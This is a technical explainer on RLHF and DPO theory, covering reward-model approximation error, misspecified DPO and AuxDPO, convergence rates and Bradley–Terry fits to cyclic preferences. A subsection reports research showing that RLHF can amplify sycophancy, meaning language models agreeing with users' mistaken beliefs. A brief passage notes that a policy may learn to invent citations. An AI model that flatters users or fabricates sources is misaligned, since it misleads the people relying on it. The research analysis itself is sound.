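Suppose responses A, B and C have a single feature with values 0, 0.1 and 1, and true rewards of 0.1, 0 and 1. The reward model can be any straight line, and the nearest one is within 0.095 of all three rewards, so 2ε is 0.19. But if the dataset compares only A with B, the fitted line slopes downwards and ranks A above C. Without a KL penalty, the policy then picks A, whose true reward is 0.9 below C's.

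Carrying the approximation error through the first two steps repairs the proof. An error of ε in each reward changes a win probability by at most ε/2, since the logistic curve's slope never exceeds 1/4. The mean of the e values can therefore be as large as ε/2. This increases the typical gap error by at most ε/γ, and the loss by at most ε/γ times the coverage term. The extra loss is still proportional to ε and doesn't shrink with more data, but the multiplier can be much larger than 2. Even with rewards between 0 and 1, 1/γ is about 5, and the coverage term in the example is 10.

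For DPO, Nika and colleagues give the bound

loss ≤ P + Λ_P · d_P/(βn) + min{ 2ε, β · KL(π_θ ‖ π*) }

again up to constants. Here d_P is the number of features in the policy, Λ_P measures their coverage, π* is the ideal policy under the KL penalty, and π_θ is its best approximation among the policies that DPO can return. They conclude that DPO can avoid the permanent error. If β shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, the last term vanishes, provided the divergence between π_θ and π* stays bounded.

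That condition is demanding because, by the formula for the ideal policy, β · KL(π_θ ‖ π*) is exactly how much worse π_θ does than π* on the penalized objective. As β shrinks, π* puts nearly all its probability on the best responses. If π_θ keeps giving 10% of its probability to a response whose reward is 0.4 below the best, β · KL(π_θ ‖ π*) approaches at least 0.04 instead of zero. DPO therefore avoids the error only if its policy class contains policies that get closer and closer to the best one as β shrinks. This replaces an assumption about the reward class with one about the policy class.

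Both bounds require r* to exist, because ε is the distance from r* to the reward class. Cyclic preferences have no r*, so ε and the loss are undefined.

A theorist could instead use the reward that best fits the cyclic preferences and bound the loss measured by that reward. Suppose A beats B and B beats C 70% of the time, while C beats A 60% of the time. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the best fit ranks A first, so a policy that always answers A would have zero loss, even though C beats A in most comparisons.

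## What it means for a neural network to contain the true reward

If rewards are linear in known features, realizability requires that the true reward change by the same amount whenever the features change by the same amounts. One more unit of politeness, for instance, must add as much reward to a joke as to a medical answer. Theorists still often assume linear rewards, as in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026). *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) describes realizability as a standard assumption.

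Learning from comparisons slightly relaxes the requirement that the network class contain the true reward, because the model only has to fit the differences in reward between responses to the same prompt. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, call this weaker condition weak realizability. It allows the true reward to be any function in the class plus an amount that depends only on the prompt. For example, if people rate every answer to a hard question two points lower, the two points cancel when one rating is subtracted from another, but a model trained on the ratings themselves has to fit them.

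Nobody can write down the true reward and check whether some setting of a neural network's weights produces it. Taken literally, the assumption that the network contains the true reward is almost certainly false for many networks. A network built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, computes a function with finitely many linear pieces. If the true reward curves, for instance by depending on the square of a feature, no such network contains it. A large enough network can get as close as the developer likes, so in practice the assumption has to mean that some setting of the weights comes close enough to the true reward. A guarantee then includes an extra error term for the remaining distance, as in Nika and colleagues' bounds and, for numerical rewards, in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*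 (2026).

Approximating the true reward more closely requires a larger network, which increases the number of comparisons the guarantee requires. In Zhan and colleagues' bound, the number needed for a given accuracy grows with log N, where N measures the size of the reward class. Suppose the class contains every function that gives each possible response to a prompt one of ten scores. If ten levels are fine enough, this class satisfies realizability, but log N is 2.3 times the number of possible responses. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 responses of 100 tokens, so the guarantee would require far more comparisons than anyone could collect.

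A big network can also have a small reward class. If the developer freezes a pretrained language model and trains only a new final layer, the class is linear again, with features fixed by pretraining. Two responses with the same features then get the same reward whatever the final layer's weights are, a limit that training every layer removes.

### Smoothness in place of realizability

Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, assume that the true reward is smooth, so that a network of known size can approximate it. In their setting, d numbers describe the prompt, and the policy chooses from a fixed, finite list of responses. They make four main assumptions:

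- Rewards are bounded, and each response's reward is a smooth function of the prompt. Smoothness 2, for example, roughly means that slopes and curvatures stay within limits.
- Preferences follow Bradley–Terry, Thurstone's model or another known model of a similar shape.
- The comparisons link all the responses, directly or through others, and no link rests on only a few judgments.
- Preferences are clear, meaning that the best response rarely has a close competitor.

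The clear-preference assumption matters only for the policy. Without it, they can still bound the error in the rewards by splitting it in two. The stochastic error comes from having a finite number of comparisons, n, and grows with the network. The approximation error is the error of the best network in the class, and shrinks as the network grows. For a network of fixed width and depth M, leaving out constants and logarithms, the two are

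stochastic error ≈ M / √n

approximation error ≈ M^(−2s/d)

where s is the smoothness. They balance when M is n^(d/(2d + 4s)), and the average squared error in the rewards then shrinks in proportion to n^(−s/(d + 2s)).

With smoothness 2 and 100 inputs, the exponent is −1/52, so halving the squared error takes 2^52 (about 4.5 quadrillion) times as much data. With 5 inputs, the exponent is −2/9, and halving the squared error takes about 23 times as much data.

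The policy's loss shrinks more slowly still. If the policy always picks the response with the highest fitted reward, Luo and colleagues bound its loss by a multiple of the cube root of the squared error. A simpler argument gives a bound proportional to the square root. The policy picks a worse response only if the errors in the two responses' fitted rewards add up to at least the gap between their true rewards, so its loss on any prompt is at most twice the largest error. Halving this bound requires quartering the squared error.

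The rate improves when near-ties between responses are rare. Luo and colleagues assume that the share of prompts on which the best response beats some competitor less than 50% + t of the time is at most a constant times t^(α/(1 − α)), for some α between 0 and 1. The loss is then at most a multiple of the squared error to the power 1/(3 − 2α). If the win rates are spread evenly between 50% and 100%, α is 1/2 and this power is the square root, so the rate is better than the square root only if near-ties are rarer than in the even spread. Wide reward gaps weaken the bound because, as in the linear case, its constant grows steeply with the largest allowed gap.

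Luo and colleagues illustrated the trade-off between the two errors with simulated data. They trained networks with between 64 and about 20 million parameters on 16,384 comparisons of two responses, with 10 inputs. The loss fell and then rose as the networks grew, but a wide range of sizes did nearly as well as the best. In another simulation, replacing the win rates for 10% to 80% of the comparisons with random values between 40% and 60% raised the loss. This only shows that noisy labels are harmful, because the true reward gaps stayed the same, although they present it as evidence for the value of clear preferences.

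### One network for both responses

Sun and colleagues' convergence theorem covers a setup closer to how developers build reward models, in which a single network scores the embedding of each response separately. A network that took both embeddings at once would have twice as many inputs, and swapping the responses might not reverse its prediction. With separate scoring, the convergence rate depends only on the dimension d of one embedding.

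Sun and colleagues bound the KL divergence between the true and predicted win rates, capped so that a single extreme prediction can't make it infinite. Leaving out logarithms, it shrinks in proportion to

n^(−ks/(ks + d))

where k lies between 1 and 2, and is larger when win rates near 0% or 100% are rarer. With k = 2, the exponent is exactly twice Luo and colleagues'. The two results are roughly comparable, because with bounded rewards the KL divergence is proportional to the squared error in the reward gaps. The table gives the increase in data needed to halve each error when the smoothness is 2.

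| Error to halve | 5 inputs | 100 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Squared reward error (Luo and colleagues' rate) | 23 times | 2^52 times |
| Policy loss, using the square root of that error | 512 times | 2^104 times |
| KL error in win rates (Sun and colleagues' rate, k = 2) | 4.8 times | 2^26 times |

So part of the 2^52 comes from a loose proof, but 2^26 is still about 67 million. A better proof is unlikely to lower the number much further. In ordinary regression, Charles Stone showed in 1982 that no method can guarantee a faster rate than n^(−2s/(2s + d)) for every function of smoothness s.

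These theorems therefore explain little about why reward models for language work. With LLaMA 7B's 4,096 features as inputs, Luo and colleagues' factor becomes 2^2050. The networks in their theorem are also far larger than real ones. For a million comparisons and 100 inputs, the formulas give nearly two million layers, each about a billion units wide. A language model also has no fixed list of responses to choose from.

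If developers get useful reward models from far less data, the true reward must be much simpler than an arbitrary smooth function of all those features. Perhaps it depends on only a few directions in the embedding, in which case a factor like 23 or 4.8 is more accurate. This is plausible because pretraining already gives the model features that capture a lot about a text. But both theorems use the full input dimension, and measuring the effective dimension of the true reward would require already knowing much about it.

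Sun and colleagues also assume that the embedding is fixed and that the true reward is a smooth function of it, which is another form of realizability. If a correct solution and a copy with one wrong digit have almost the same embedding, the reward has to change sharply over a tiny distance, so the smoothness assumption either fails or holds only with a huge constant. Their condition on the training loss is also hard to check, because nobody knows the lowest possible loss for a large network.

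### When the policy determines the rewards

DPO computes rewards from the policy, so it can represent a reward only if some policy in its class produces that reward. For DPO, realizability therefore means that the class contains the policy that maximizes expected true reward minus the KL penalty.

*Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (Viano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the policy class contains the ideal policy for every reward within a given range, and notes that even deriving DPO's loss requires this. Taken literally, such a class is as large as the class of all bounded rewards, so a bound that grows with the size of the class has the problem described above. If there is a single true reward, the class only needs to contain the ideal policy for that reward. Under the DPO guarantee the paper quotes, raising the largest reward from 1 to 5 multiplies the required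 number of comparisons by about 220 million.

Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, explain why a policy has a harder target than a reward model. A reward model scores a finished response. A policy writes one token at a time, so its probability for the first token has to reflect the rewards of everything that might follow. Suppose the reference policy continues a certain opening well half the time, for a reward of 1, and badly half the time, for a reward of 0. The ideal policy treats this opening as worth

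β log( ½e^(1/β) + ½ )

which is 0.62 when β is 1 and 0.93 when β is 0.1. The policy's target therefore depends on β and on the reference policy's habits, even if the reward itself is a simple function of the finished text.

### A policy that gets worse with perfect data

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, work out what DPO does when its class is too small. They assume unlimited comparisons that follow Bradley–Terry exactly. DPO then picks the policy whose implied rewards minimize

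the sum over pairs of (number of comparisons) × KL(true win rate ‖ fitted win rate)

DPO performs a KL projection of the true reward onto the rewards that the policy class can represent, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. The weights matter only when no policy fits every pair exactly, in which case DPO fits the common pairs at the expense of the rare ones.

The example has three responses, A, B and C, with true rewards 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. It starts at θ = 0, where all three are equally likely and the average reward is 1. Raising the probability of A always lowers that of B, so, apart from a constant, the implied rewards have the form a, −a and 0, where a = βθ.

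Suppose almost all the comparisons are between A and C. The true gap between them is 1, and DPO matches it by setting a = 1. This gives B, the best response, an implied reward of −1. The table shows the resulting policy for β = 1, along with the results for other datasets.

| Training | a | Probabilities of A, B and C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 1.00 |
| DPO, almost all comparisons A against C | 1 | 67%, 9%, 24% | 0.85 |
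| DPO, all three pairs equally common | −0.43 | 21%, 48%, 31% | 1.17 |
| DPO, almost all comparisons A against B | −0.5 | 19%, 51%, 31% | 1.20 |
| RLHF with the true reward | −1.0 | 9%, 66%, 25% | 1.42 |

DPO makes the policy worse than it was at the start when more than about 65% of comparisons are between A and C and the other two pairs are equally common. Neither more data nor better optimization helps.

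Two-stage RLHF avoids this if its reward model can give each response its own score. Unlimited data then determine all three scores, even if the pairs are very unbalanced, as long as some comparisons involve B. Reinforcement learning searches the same one-parameter policy class, but it maximizes average reward minus the penalty instead of fitting win rates. The penalty is zero for the starting policy, so the best policy's average reward can't be lower than the starting policy's.

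This advantage depends on the reward model being right. Shi and colleagues compare the methods assuming unlimited data and perfect optimization. If only the policy class is too small, RLHF does at least as well as DPO, but if only the reward class is too small, DPO does at least as well as RLHF. If both are too small, either method can do better, though they perform equally well when the two classes represent exactly the same rewards. A small reward class is a realistic worry, since OpenAI trained the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT with a reward model of only 6 billion parameters.

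Shi and colleagues tested these predictions on GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model, using an online version of DPO. RLHF did better than DPO when they froze the first half of the policy's layers and gave RLHF a perfect reward model. DPO did better when they trained the whole policy but froze most of the reward model.

It's less clear how often the failure in the three-response example occurs in practice. A language model may have billions of parameters and only tens of thousands of training comparisons, each of a different pair. It may be able to fit all of them, in which case DPO doesn't have to fit one pair worse to fit another better. The model could still do badly on new responses, but the cause would be poor generalization rather than a conflict between the pairs in the data.

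### The AuxDPO remedy

Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, a modification of DPO that adds an adjustable offset to the implied reward of each training response, so the fitted rewards no longer have to be ones the policy can represent. Unconstrained offsets could fit every label and leave the policy unchanged, so AuxDPO allows only offsets that wouldn't affect the direction in which RLHF first moves the policy. Formally, the product of each response's offset and the gradient of its log-probability must average to zero over the reference policy's responses.

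In the three-response example, this condition requires A and B to have the same offset. Setting the offset to 1.5 for A and B and to 0 for C, with a = −0.5, gives A, B and C fitted rewards of 1, 2 and 0, which are their true rewards. AuxDPO finds this solution regardless of how common each pair is, so it always raises the probability of B. It doesn't reach the RLHF policy in the table, because the two methods agree only when β is large enough to keep the policy close to its starting point. Gopalan and colleagues' general analysis has the same restriction.

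In tests on three language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, AuxDPO beat DPO at giving the preferred response a higher probability in all 12 combinations of model, benchmark and training data. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, Llama 3.1 8B initially answered 25.4% correctly.

| Training data | DPO | AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|
| General preference data (UltraFeedback) | 27.1% | 39.3% |
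| Other questions from MMLU-Pro | 46.6% | 52.0% |

These are large gains, but they don't show that DPO did worse because its policy class was too small, since the experiment departs from the theory in more than one way. In the MMLU-Pro training pairs, the correct answer always beats the incorrect one, and no finite Bradley–Terry scores produce a win rate of 100%.

The offsets also work differently in practice. The theory assumes many more possible responses than parameters, so many patterns of offsets meet the condition. In training, only the responses in the dataset have offsets, and these are usually far fewer than the parameters. If the gradients for these responses are linearly independent, as seems likely, only offsets of zero meet the condition exactly. For large models, AuxDPO replaces the condition with a penalty, which allows nonzero offsets. These might help simply by absorbing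 labels that are hard to fit.

Gopalan and colleagues got better evidence by varying how much of the model they trained. AuxDPO had a clear advantage when they trained only the last block of layers or a small add-on to it, the cases where a limited policy class should do the most harm. Its advantage on benchmarks unrelated to the training data is harder to explain this way, since it was large even when they trained the whole model.

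### Testing a reward model's fit

Developers can't test whether the true reward is in the class, but they can measure how well the fitted reward predicts new comparisons. They often check calibration, meaning whether responses with a predicted 70% chance of winning win 70% of the time. This check is easy to pass, since a reward model that gives every response the same score predicts 50% for every pair and is perfectly calibrated if the order of the responses is random.

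A stronger test uses two independent labels for each held-out pair, from annotators chosen at random. If the true win rate is p and the model predicts q, the average squared difference between the prediction and a label is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The p(1 − p) part is noise that no model can remove. Two labels disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), so half the disagreement rate estimates the noise. Subtracting this estimate from the average squared difference leaves the model's own squared error. If p is 70%, the labels disagree 42% of the time and the noise is 0.21. A model that predicts 50% has an average squared difference of 0.25, and subtracting the noise leaves 0.04, the square of its 20-point error.

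The developer can then repeat the test with larger reward models trained on the same comparisons. If the error falls, the smaller models' classes may have been too small, although the larger models' better features from pretraining could also explain the improvement. If the error levels off above zero, the preferences may violate Bradley–Terry, the models may all lack the same information, or there may be too little training data. Collecting more comparisons would help to rule out a lack of data.

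Gopalan and colleagues' projection result suggests another check, which doesn't need repeated labels. If Bradley–Terry holds and the class contains the true reward, then with enough data the fit doesn't depend on how common each pair is. A developer could train one reward model on the original comparisons and another with extra weight on some kinds of pair. If the two models' predictions differ more than those of models trained on separate samples with the same weights, at least one of the two assumptions is wrong. The check also works for DPO.

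These tests all use responses like those in the dataset, but training moves the policy towards responses that the reference policy rarely produced. For example, if none of the compared responses contains an invented citation, a reward model that doesn't penalize invented citations can pass every test, and the policy may still learn to write them.

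## What a Bradley–Terry fit returns when preferences are cyclic

No reward model can reproduce a cycle, but training on cyclic preferences still runs normally. The loss falls, and with enough comparisons the rewards converge. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) works out what they converge to.

They start from the records in the dataset, each of which lists a prompt, a winner and a loser. For a given prompt, let P(A, B) be the share of records in which A won and B lost. Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce the win rates exactly when each response has a positive number h such that

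P(A, B) / P(B, A) = h(A) / h(B)

for every pair that annotators compared. Here h is the strength from the older form of the model. If annotators compared every pair, this condition is the product test in another form.

### Winners and losers drawn separately

Pukdee and colleagues also show that the condition holds if the winner and the loser of each record are drawn independently from two distributions. Suppose the winner is A, B or C with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the loser with probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50%. Then A beats B in 15% of draws and B beats A in 6%, so A's odds against B are 2.5 to 1. B has the same odds against C. A's odds against C are 25 to 4, or 6.25 to 1, which is 2.5 × 2.5. Each response's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability as a winner to its probability as a loser.

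When preferences are cyclic, which response loses depends on which one wins. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time, and annotators compare the three pairs equally often. Each response then makes up a third of the winners and a third of the losers. If winners and losers were drawn independently in these proportions, each response would be as likely to beat another as to lose to it. But B is the loser in 70% of A's wins, and C is the loser in 70% of B's wins.

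Pukdee and colleagues suggest checking whether a dataset's winning and losing responses are independent. They warn that Bradley–Terry may be a poor fit if, for example, the winning responses are edited versions of the losing ones. This check can raise false alarms, because independence is sufficient for Bradley–Terry but not necessary. If the model holds, some independent process would give the same win rates, but the data may have come from a different process. The usual procedure of sampling two responses from one policy and asking which is better generally doesn't give independent winners and losers, even when Bradley–Terry is exactly right. An excellent response beats average and poor responses almost equally often, while an average response mostly beats poor ones, so knowing the winner gives some information about the loser. If annotators compare each edited response only with its original,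 the comparisons form no loops and can't contradict the model unless one side always wins.

### A projection weighted by the comparisons

With unlimited data, the average training loss equals a constant plus

the sum over pairs of (share of comparisons) × KL(true win rate ‖ fitted win rate)

Pukdee and colleagues conclude that training performs a KL projection, which finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to the true win rates in this weighted sense. Gopalan and colleagues' result for DPO has the same form, but the misfit there came from a policy class that was too small, whereas a cycle causes a misfit in any class. As with DPO, the fit gives more weight to common pairs than to rare ones.

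If each response can have its own score, setting the derivatives of the loss to zero shows that the best fit predicts the correct total number of wins for every response, even if it gets individual pairs wrong. When annotators compare all pairs equally often, the fitted rewards therefore rank responses by Borda score, a result that *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) credits to Siththaranjan and colleagues.

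Pukdee and colleagues tested the projection on simulated data. They altered a set of Bradley–Terry win rates so that no scores could produce them, but kept the best-fitting rewards the same. They then trained a small network on samples from each of the original and altered sets of win rates.

| Win rates | Comparisons | Typical error in rewards | Average error in win rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow Bradley–Terry | 128 | 0.24 | 6.9 points |
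| Follow Bradley–Terry | 131,072 | 0.10 | 2.8 points |
| Violate Bradley–Terry | 128 | 0.25 | 10.2 points |
| Violate Bradley–Terry | 131,072 | 0.07 | 6.6 points |

The rewards converged about equally well whether or not the preferences violated the Bradley–Terry model, so a developer who only watched the rewards stabilize would see no sign of a problem. But the errors in the predicted win rates were much larger when the preferences violated the model, and more data couldn't remove them.

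### One cycle and three winners

Take the cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. If annotators compare the three pairs equally often, each response wins half of its comparisons. The best fit gives all three the same reward and predicts 50% for every pair.

Now suppose annotators compare A with B and B with C ten times as often as A with C. By symmetry, the fitted gap g between A and B equals the gap between B and C. Matching A's total wins requires

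10σ(g) + σ(2g) = 10 × 0.7 + 0.3

which gives g = 0.63. The fit puts A above B with a probability of 65%, close to the true 70%, but it puts A above C with a probability of 78%, when the true rate is 30%. With β = 1 and a reference policy that produces the three responses equally often, the KL-penalized policy answers A 55% of the time, B 29% and C 16%. With β = 0.1, it answers A 99.8% of the time.

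People's preferences are the same in every row of the next table. Only the comparison counts change.

| Pairs compared ten times as often as the third | Fitted order | Fitted rate for first over last | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B and B–C | A, B, C | 78% | 30% |
| B–C and C–A | B, C, A | 78% | 30% |
| C–A and A–B | C, A, B | 78% | 30% |

A much smaller imbalance also produces a winner. If annotators compare the first two pairs only 10% more often than the third, A's reward is about 0.03 higher than B's, and a policy trained without a KL penalty would always answer A. Even if annotators compare every pair equally often, one response will usually come out ahead, because the labels in a finite sample will rarely split exactly 70 to 30 on every pair. If a developer repeatedly collected new labels and refit the model, each response would come first about a third of the time, however many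 labels each round included.

### What happens to the best policy

No reward function can represent cyclic preferences, so a theorist may state a guarantee in terms of the best-fitting reward instead. The guarantee can still be correct, but which policy counts as best then depends on how often the developer had each pair of responses compared.

If three developers ask the same population about the same responses, but each uses a different row of the table, then with a weak enough penalty their policies answer A, B and C respectively. Each developer has a valid guarantee, yet people prefer the first policy to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, each 70% of the time. Collecting more data would not resolve the disagreement, because it would make each developer more certain of their own answer.

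During online training, the answer with the highest fitted reward can keep changing. If the policy mostly answers A, most informative comparisons pit A against B or C, as in the last row of the table, and the refitted reward puts C first. Once the policy mostly answers C, refitting puts B first for the same reason, and then A again. A developer who refits the reward to only the latest comparisons could repeat this cycle indefinitely. Keeping the old comparisons would slow it down.

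Nash learning treats training as a game between two policies, and its stable solution here is to give each of the three responses a third of the time.

### A reward that points the other way

A misfit can also reverse the sign of a reward difference that a developer cares about. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) studies language models' tendency to agree with users who are wrong. When the KL penalty is strong, RLHF increases this tendency on a given prompt if responses that agree with the user's mistake have a higher average reward than responses that correct it.

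Shapira and colleagues want to predict this reward gap from the preferences. They pair each agreeing response with each correcting one, take the log-odds that annotators prefer the agreeing response, and average over the pairs. Under Bradley–Terry, this average equals the gap in average reward.

The counterexample has four responses. A and B agree with the user, while C and D correct the user's mistake. The starting policy produces A 10% of the time, B 50%, C 30% and D 10%, and these frequencies also determine how often annotators compare each pair.

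| Agreeing response | Win rate against C | Win rate against D |
|---|---|---|
| A | 41.4% | 12.6% |
| B | 35.6% | 98.0% |

A beats B 49.1% of the time, and D beats C 94.4% of the time. B usually beats D, D usually beats C, and C usually beats B, so the three form a cycle. The average log-odds favour agreeing by 0.316, but the Bradley–Terry fit gives the correcting responses the higher average reward, by 0.066. The case is more worrying if the two groups swap roles, because the log-odds then favour correction while the fitted reward favours agreement.

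This reversal depends partly on how we summarize the data. B's log-odds against D are 3.9, enough to outweigh the other three pairs, which all favour correction. If we count wins instead, the agreeing responses win only 48.4% of their comparisons with correcting ones. The fit reproduces that figure exactly, because it matches total wins, so in this example the fitted reward and the win count both slightly favour correction.

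Shapira and colleagues also prove a condition under which the sign is safe. Suppose every true and fitted win rate between the two groups lies between δ and 1 − δ, and the fit's average error on those pairs is ε. The fitted reward then favours agreement whenever the average log-odds exceed

ε / (δ(1 − δ))

If the win rates lie between 10% and 90% and the average error is 5 percentage points, the threshold is 0.56, which corresponds to a win rate of about 64%. In the counterexample, the 98% win rate and the average error of 17 points raise the threshold to nearly 9, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

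The paper also reports the scores that public reward models gave to agreeing and correcting responses. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts containing a user's mistaken belief, the agreeing responses had the higher average score. The preferences behind those scores weren't measured, so we can't tell how often a Bradley–Terry misfit reverses the sign in practice.

### How likely a majority cycle is

Measured cycle rates vary widely with the judge and the counting method. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, instead make an assumption about how people rank responses and calculate how often the majority's preferences would form a cycle, given a panel of m annotators and n responses to one prompt.

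They first prove that, if there are no ties, some reward puts every pair in the order that the majority prefers exactly when the majority's preferences contain no cycle. This requirement is much weaker than Bradley–Terry because it ignores the size of each majority. They then assume that each annotator has a complete, consistent ranking of all n responses, drawn independently and uniformly from the possible rankings. Social choice theorists call this assumption impartial culture. With at least three annotators,

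P(cycle) ≥ 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n)

for positive constants c₁ and c₂ that don't depend on m or n, so a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows.

The proof is easiest to follow with three annotators. Their rankings of three responses have 6³ = 216 equally likely combinations, and 12 of these produce a majority cycle, so the probability of a cycle is 1/18. Splitting n responses into separate groups of three gives ⌊n/3⌋ independent chances of a cycle. The probability of at least one cycle is therefore no less than 1 − (17/18)^⌊n/3⌋.

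| Responses | Lower bound on the probability of a cycle |
|---|---|
| 9 | 16% |
| 30 | 44% |
| 100 | 85% |
| 300 | 99.7% |

The true probabilities are higher, because the proof ignores groups of three that overlap.

Annotators don't rank responses uniformly at random, so Liu and colleagues extend the result to what they call the Luce model. It gives each response a positive weight and uses the same formula for rankings as Plackett–Luce, though they say the two shouldn't be confused. All annotators share the same weights, which must stay between two fixed positive limits as n grows. The bound has the same form, but its constants now depend on those limits and on the number of annotators.

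Liu and colleagues conclude that reward-based methods cannot fully capture human preferences. Their assumptions don't support that conclusion if the annotators are a sample from a larger population. Because the rankings follow Plackett–Luce, a new annotator's choice between any two responses follows Bradley–Terry exactly. The population's preferences therefore have a true reward and contain no cycles. Cycles appear only because the majority in a small panel of annotators sometimes differs from the majority in the population.

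Such accidental cycles become rarer with more annotators. For example, three responses with weights of 49, 21 and 9 have pairwise win rates of 70%, 70% and 84.5%. A panel of three annotators has a majority cycle 1.7% of the time, while a panel of 101 practically never has one. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) says Liu and colleagues showed that cycles become certain as the number of annotators grows, but in their theorem it is the number of responses that grows.

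Uniformly random rankings are a special case because every pair is exactly tied in the population, so even a huge panel's majority depends on chance. The resulting cycles have small margins. With 1,001 annotators, a typical win rate is within two percentage points of 50%, so a reward model that scores all responses equally is almost right. The Luce model also produces more near-ties as the number of responses, n, grows, because the weights must stay within a fixed range and so get closer together.

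The theorem is more relevant when the panel is the whole population of interest, such as a committee of three whose members each have a fixed ranking. Even then, the assumption of independent random rankings makes cycles more common than they would be among real annotators, who tend to agree that gibberish is bad and rank near-copies of a response close together. Some kinds of disagreement never cause cycles. If annotators differ only in their ideal answer length, and each likes an answer less the further its length is from that ideal, an odd number of them cannot have a majority cycle, as the economist Duncan Black showed in 1948.

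Social choice theorists have made similar objections for decades. *The impartial culture maximizes the probability of majority cycles*, by Tsetlin, Regenwetter and Grofman, treats uniform rankings as a worst case, although cycles are more likely in some populations. In *An Implication of the k-option Condorcet jury mechanism*, List and Goodin (2001) find that with three options and a slight but systematic departure from uniform rankings, the probability of a cycle usually goes to zero as the number of voters grows, but in some cases goes to one. It goes to one only when the population itself has a cycle, which can happen when three groups each rank the options consistently but differently. Liu and colleagues estimate how common such populations are by choosing the shares of the six possible rankings at random. About 6% of the resulting populations have a cycle.

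*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) cites a review of 37 empirical studies of voting and similar choices, which concluded that majority cycles are possible but probably not widespread. It also reports simulations by Brandt and Seedig in which 15 voters prefer options close to their own position in a space of issues. A Condorcet winner, an option that a majority prefers to each of the others, existed 98% of the time with three options but only 59% of the time with 50. If there are no ties, the absence of a Condorcet winner implies a cycle, so even this more realistic model produces cycles in at least 41% of cases with 50 options. A language model can produce far more than 50 responses to a prompt, so cycles remain a theoretical concern, but a weaker one than Liu and colleagues' theorem suggests.

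The location of a cycle also matters. If one response beats all the others (a Condorcet winner), a cycle among the rest has little effect on which response a policy should favour. Under Liu and colleagues' assumptions, Condorcet winners also become rare as responses are added, but much more slowly than cycle-free preferences do. With three annotators and n responses, the probability of a Condorcet winner falls roughly as 1/√n, so quadrupling the number of responses roughly halves it.

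### When the fit still follows the majority

A Bradley–Terry fit can rank the Condorcet winner second even when there are no cycles. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, two people rank three colours in the order red, green, blue, and three people rank them blue, red, green. Blue beats each of the other colours by three votes to two. But red beats green by five votes to zero, so red has seven wins to blue's six. If each pair is compared equally often, the fit therefore ranks red first. It gives red a 58% chance of beating blue, although only 40% of the people prefer red to blue.

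Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, ask why RLHF works well despite examples like this. Their explanation is that developers usually pay for only one label per pair. They assume that every pair of responses to a prompt is compared exactly once. Different annotators may label different pairs, and the labels may form cycles. Under this assumption, they prove that the fitted reward ranks a Condorcet winner first and recovers the majority's whole ranking if one exists.

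The proof relies on counting wins. Each pair has only one label, so no response can gain extra wins by beating the same response repeatedly. A response that beats all n − 1 others has the most wins possible, so it comes first. Its best-fitting reward is infinite, but a small penalty on large rewards makes it finite without changing the order. If three labels form a cycle, each response has one win and the rewards are equal.

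The "majority" in this theorem is a single person's label, which may differ from what most people prefer. In the earlier example, the three responses have weights of 49, 21 and 9. Most people prefer A to each of the others, but if a different annotator labels each pair, A wins both of its comparisons only 59% of the time. Otherwise, by the theorem, the reward either follows the wrong labels or ties the responses because the labels form a cycle.

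The proof also applies only when annotators compare every pair of responses equally often. Xiao and colleagues note that an earlier counterexample by Noothigattu and colleagues relied on unequal counts. They point to OpenAI's practice of having an annotator rank four to nine responses, which produces one label for every pair. But a single ranking can't contain a cycle, so the theorem adds little in that case.

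A real reward model also shares its weights across prompts and responses. If it treats several similar comparisons as nearly the same, it averages their labels, as if several people had judged one pair. A lopsided result can then affect the fit more than a narrow one, as in the colours example. The theorem therefore best describes a reward model that memorizes individual labels, and developers don't want a reward model to do that.

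For datasets with several labels per pair, Xiao and colleagues propose replacing each pair's labels with one majority label. The fitted reward then ranks responses by how many others they beat, which social choice theorists call the Copeland rule. This rule ranks blue first in the colour example. In the 70% cycle, it gives all three responses equal rewards even if annotators compared some pairs ten times as often as others, provided each majority label is correct. A KL-penalized policy would then keep the reference policy's probabilities for A, B and C.

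Majority labels don't distinguish a 51% preference from a 99% preference. This may be acceptable if the developer only needs to pick the top response, but a KL-penalized policy also depends on the gaps between rewards, which majority labels don't measure.

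## Wrong link functions and choices that depend on the other options

Preferences can violate Bradley–Terry without containing cycles. Even if all annotators share the same score for every response, win rates may follow a curve other than the logistic one, or annotators' choices may depend on which other responses they see. Both kinds of violation can distort the gaps between rewards, and therefore the trained policy.

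### Random answers shrink large gaps most

Suppose again that annotators answer at random 20% of the time and otherwise follow Bradley–Terry. If A's score is d higher than B's, A wins with probability 0.1 + 0.8σ(d). A developer who doesn't account for random answers reads the log-odds of this win rate as the reward gap.

| True gap | Win rate | Fitted gap | Fitted gap as a share of the true one |
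|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59.8% | 0.40 | 79% |
| 1 | 68.5% | 0.78 | 78% |
| 2 | 80.5% | 1.42 | 71% |
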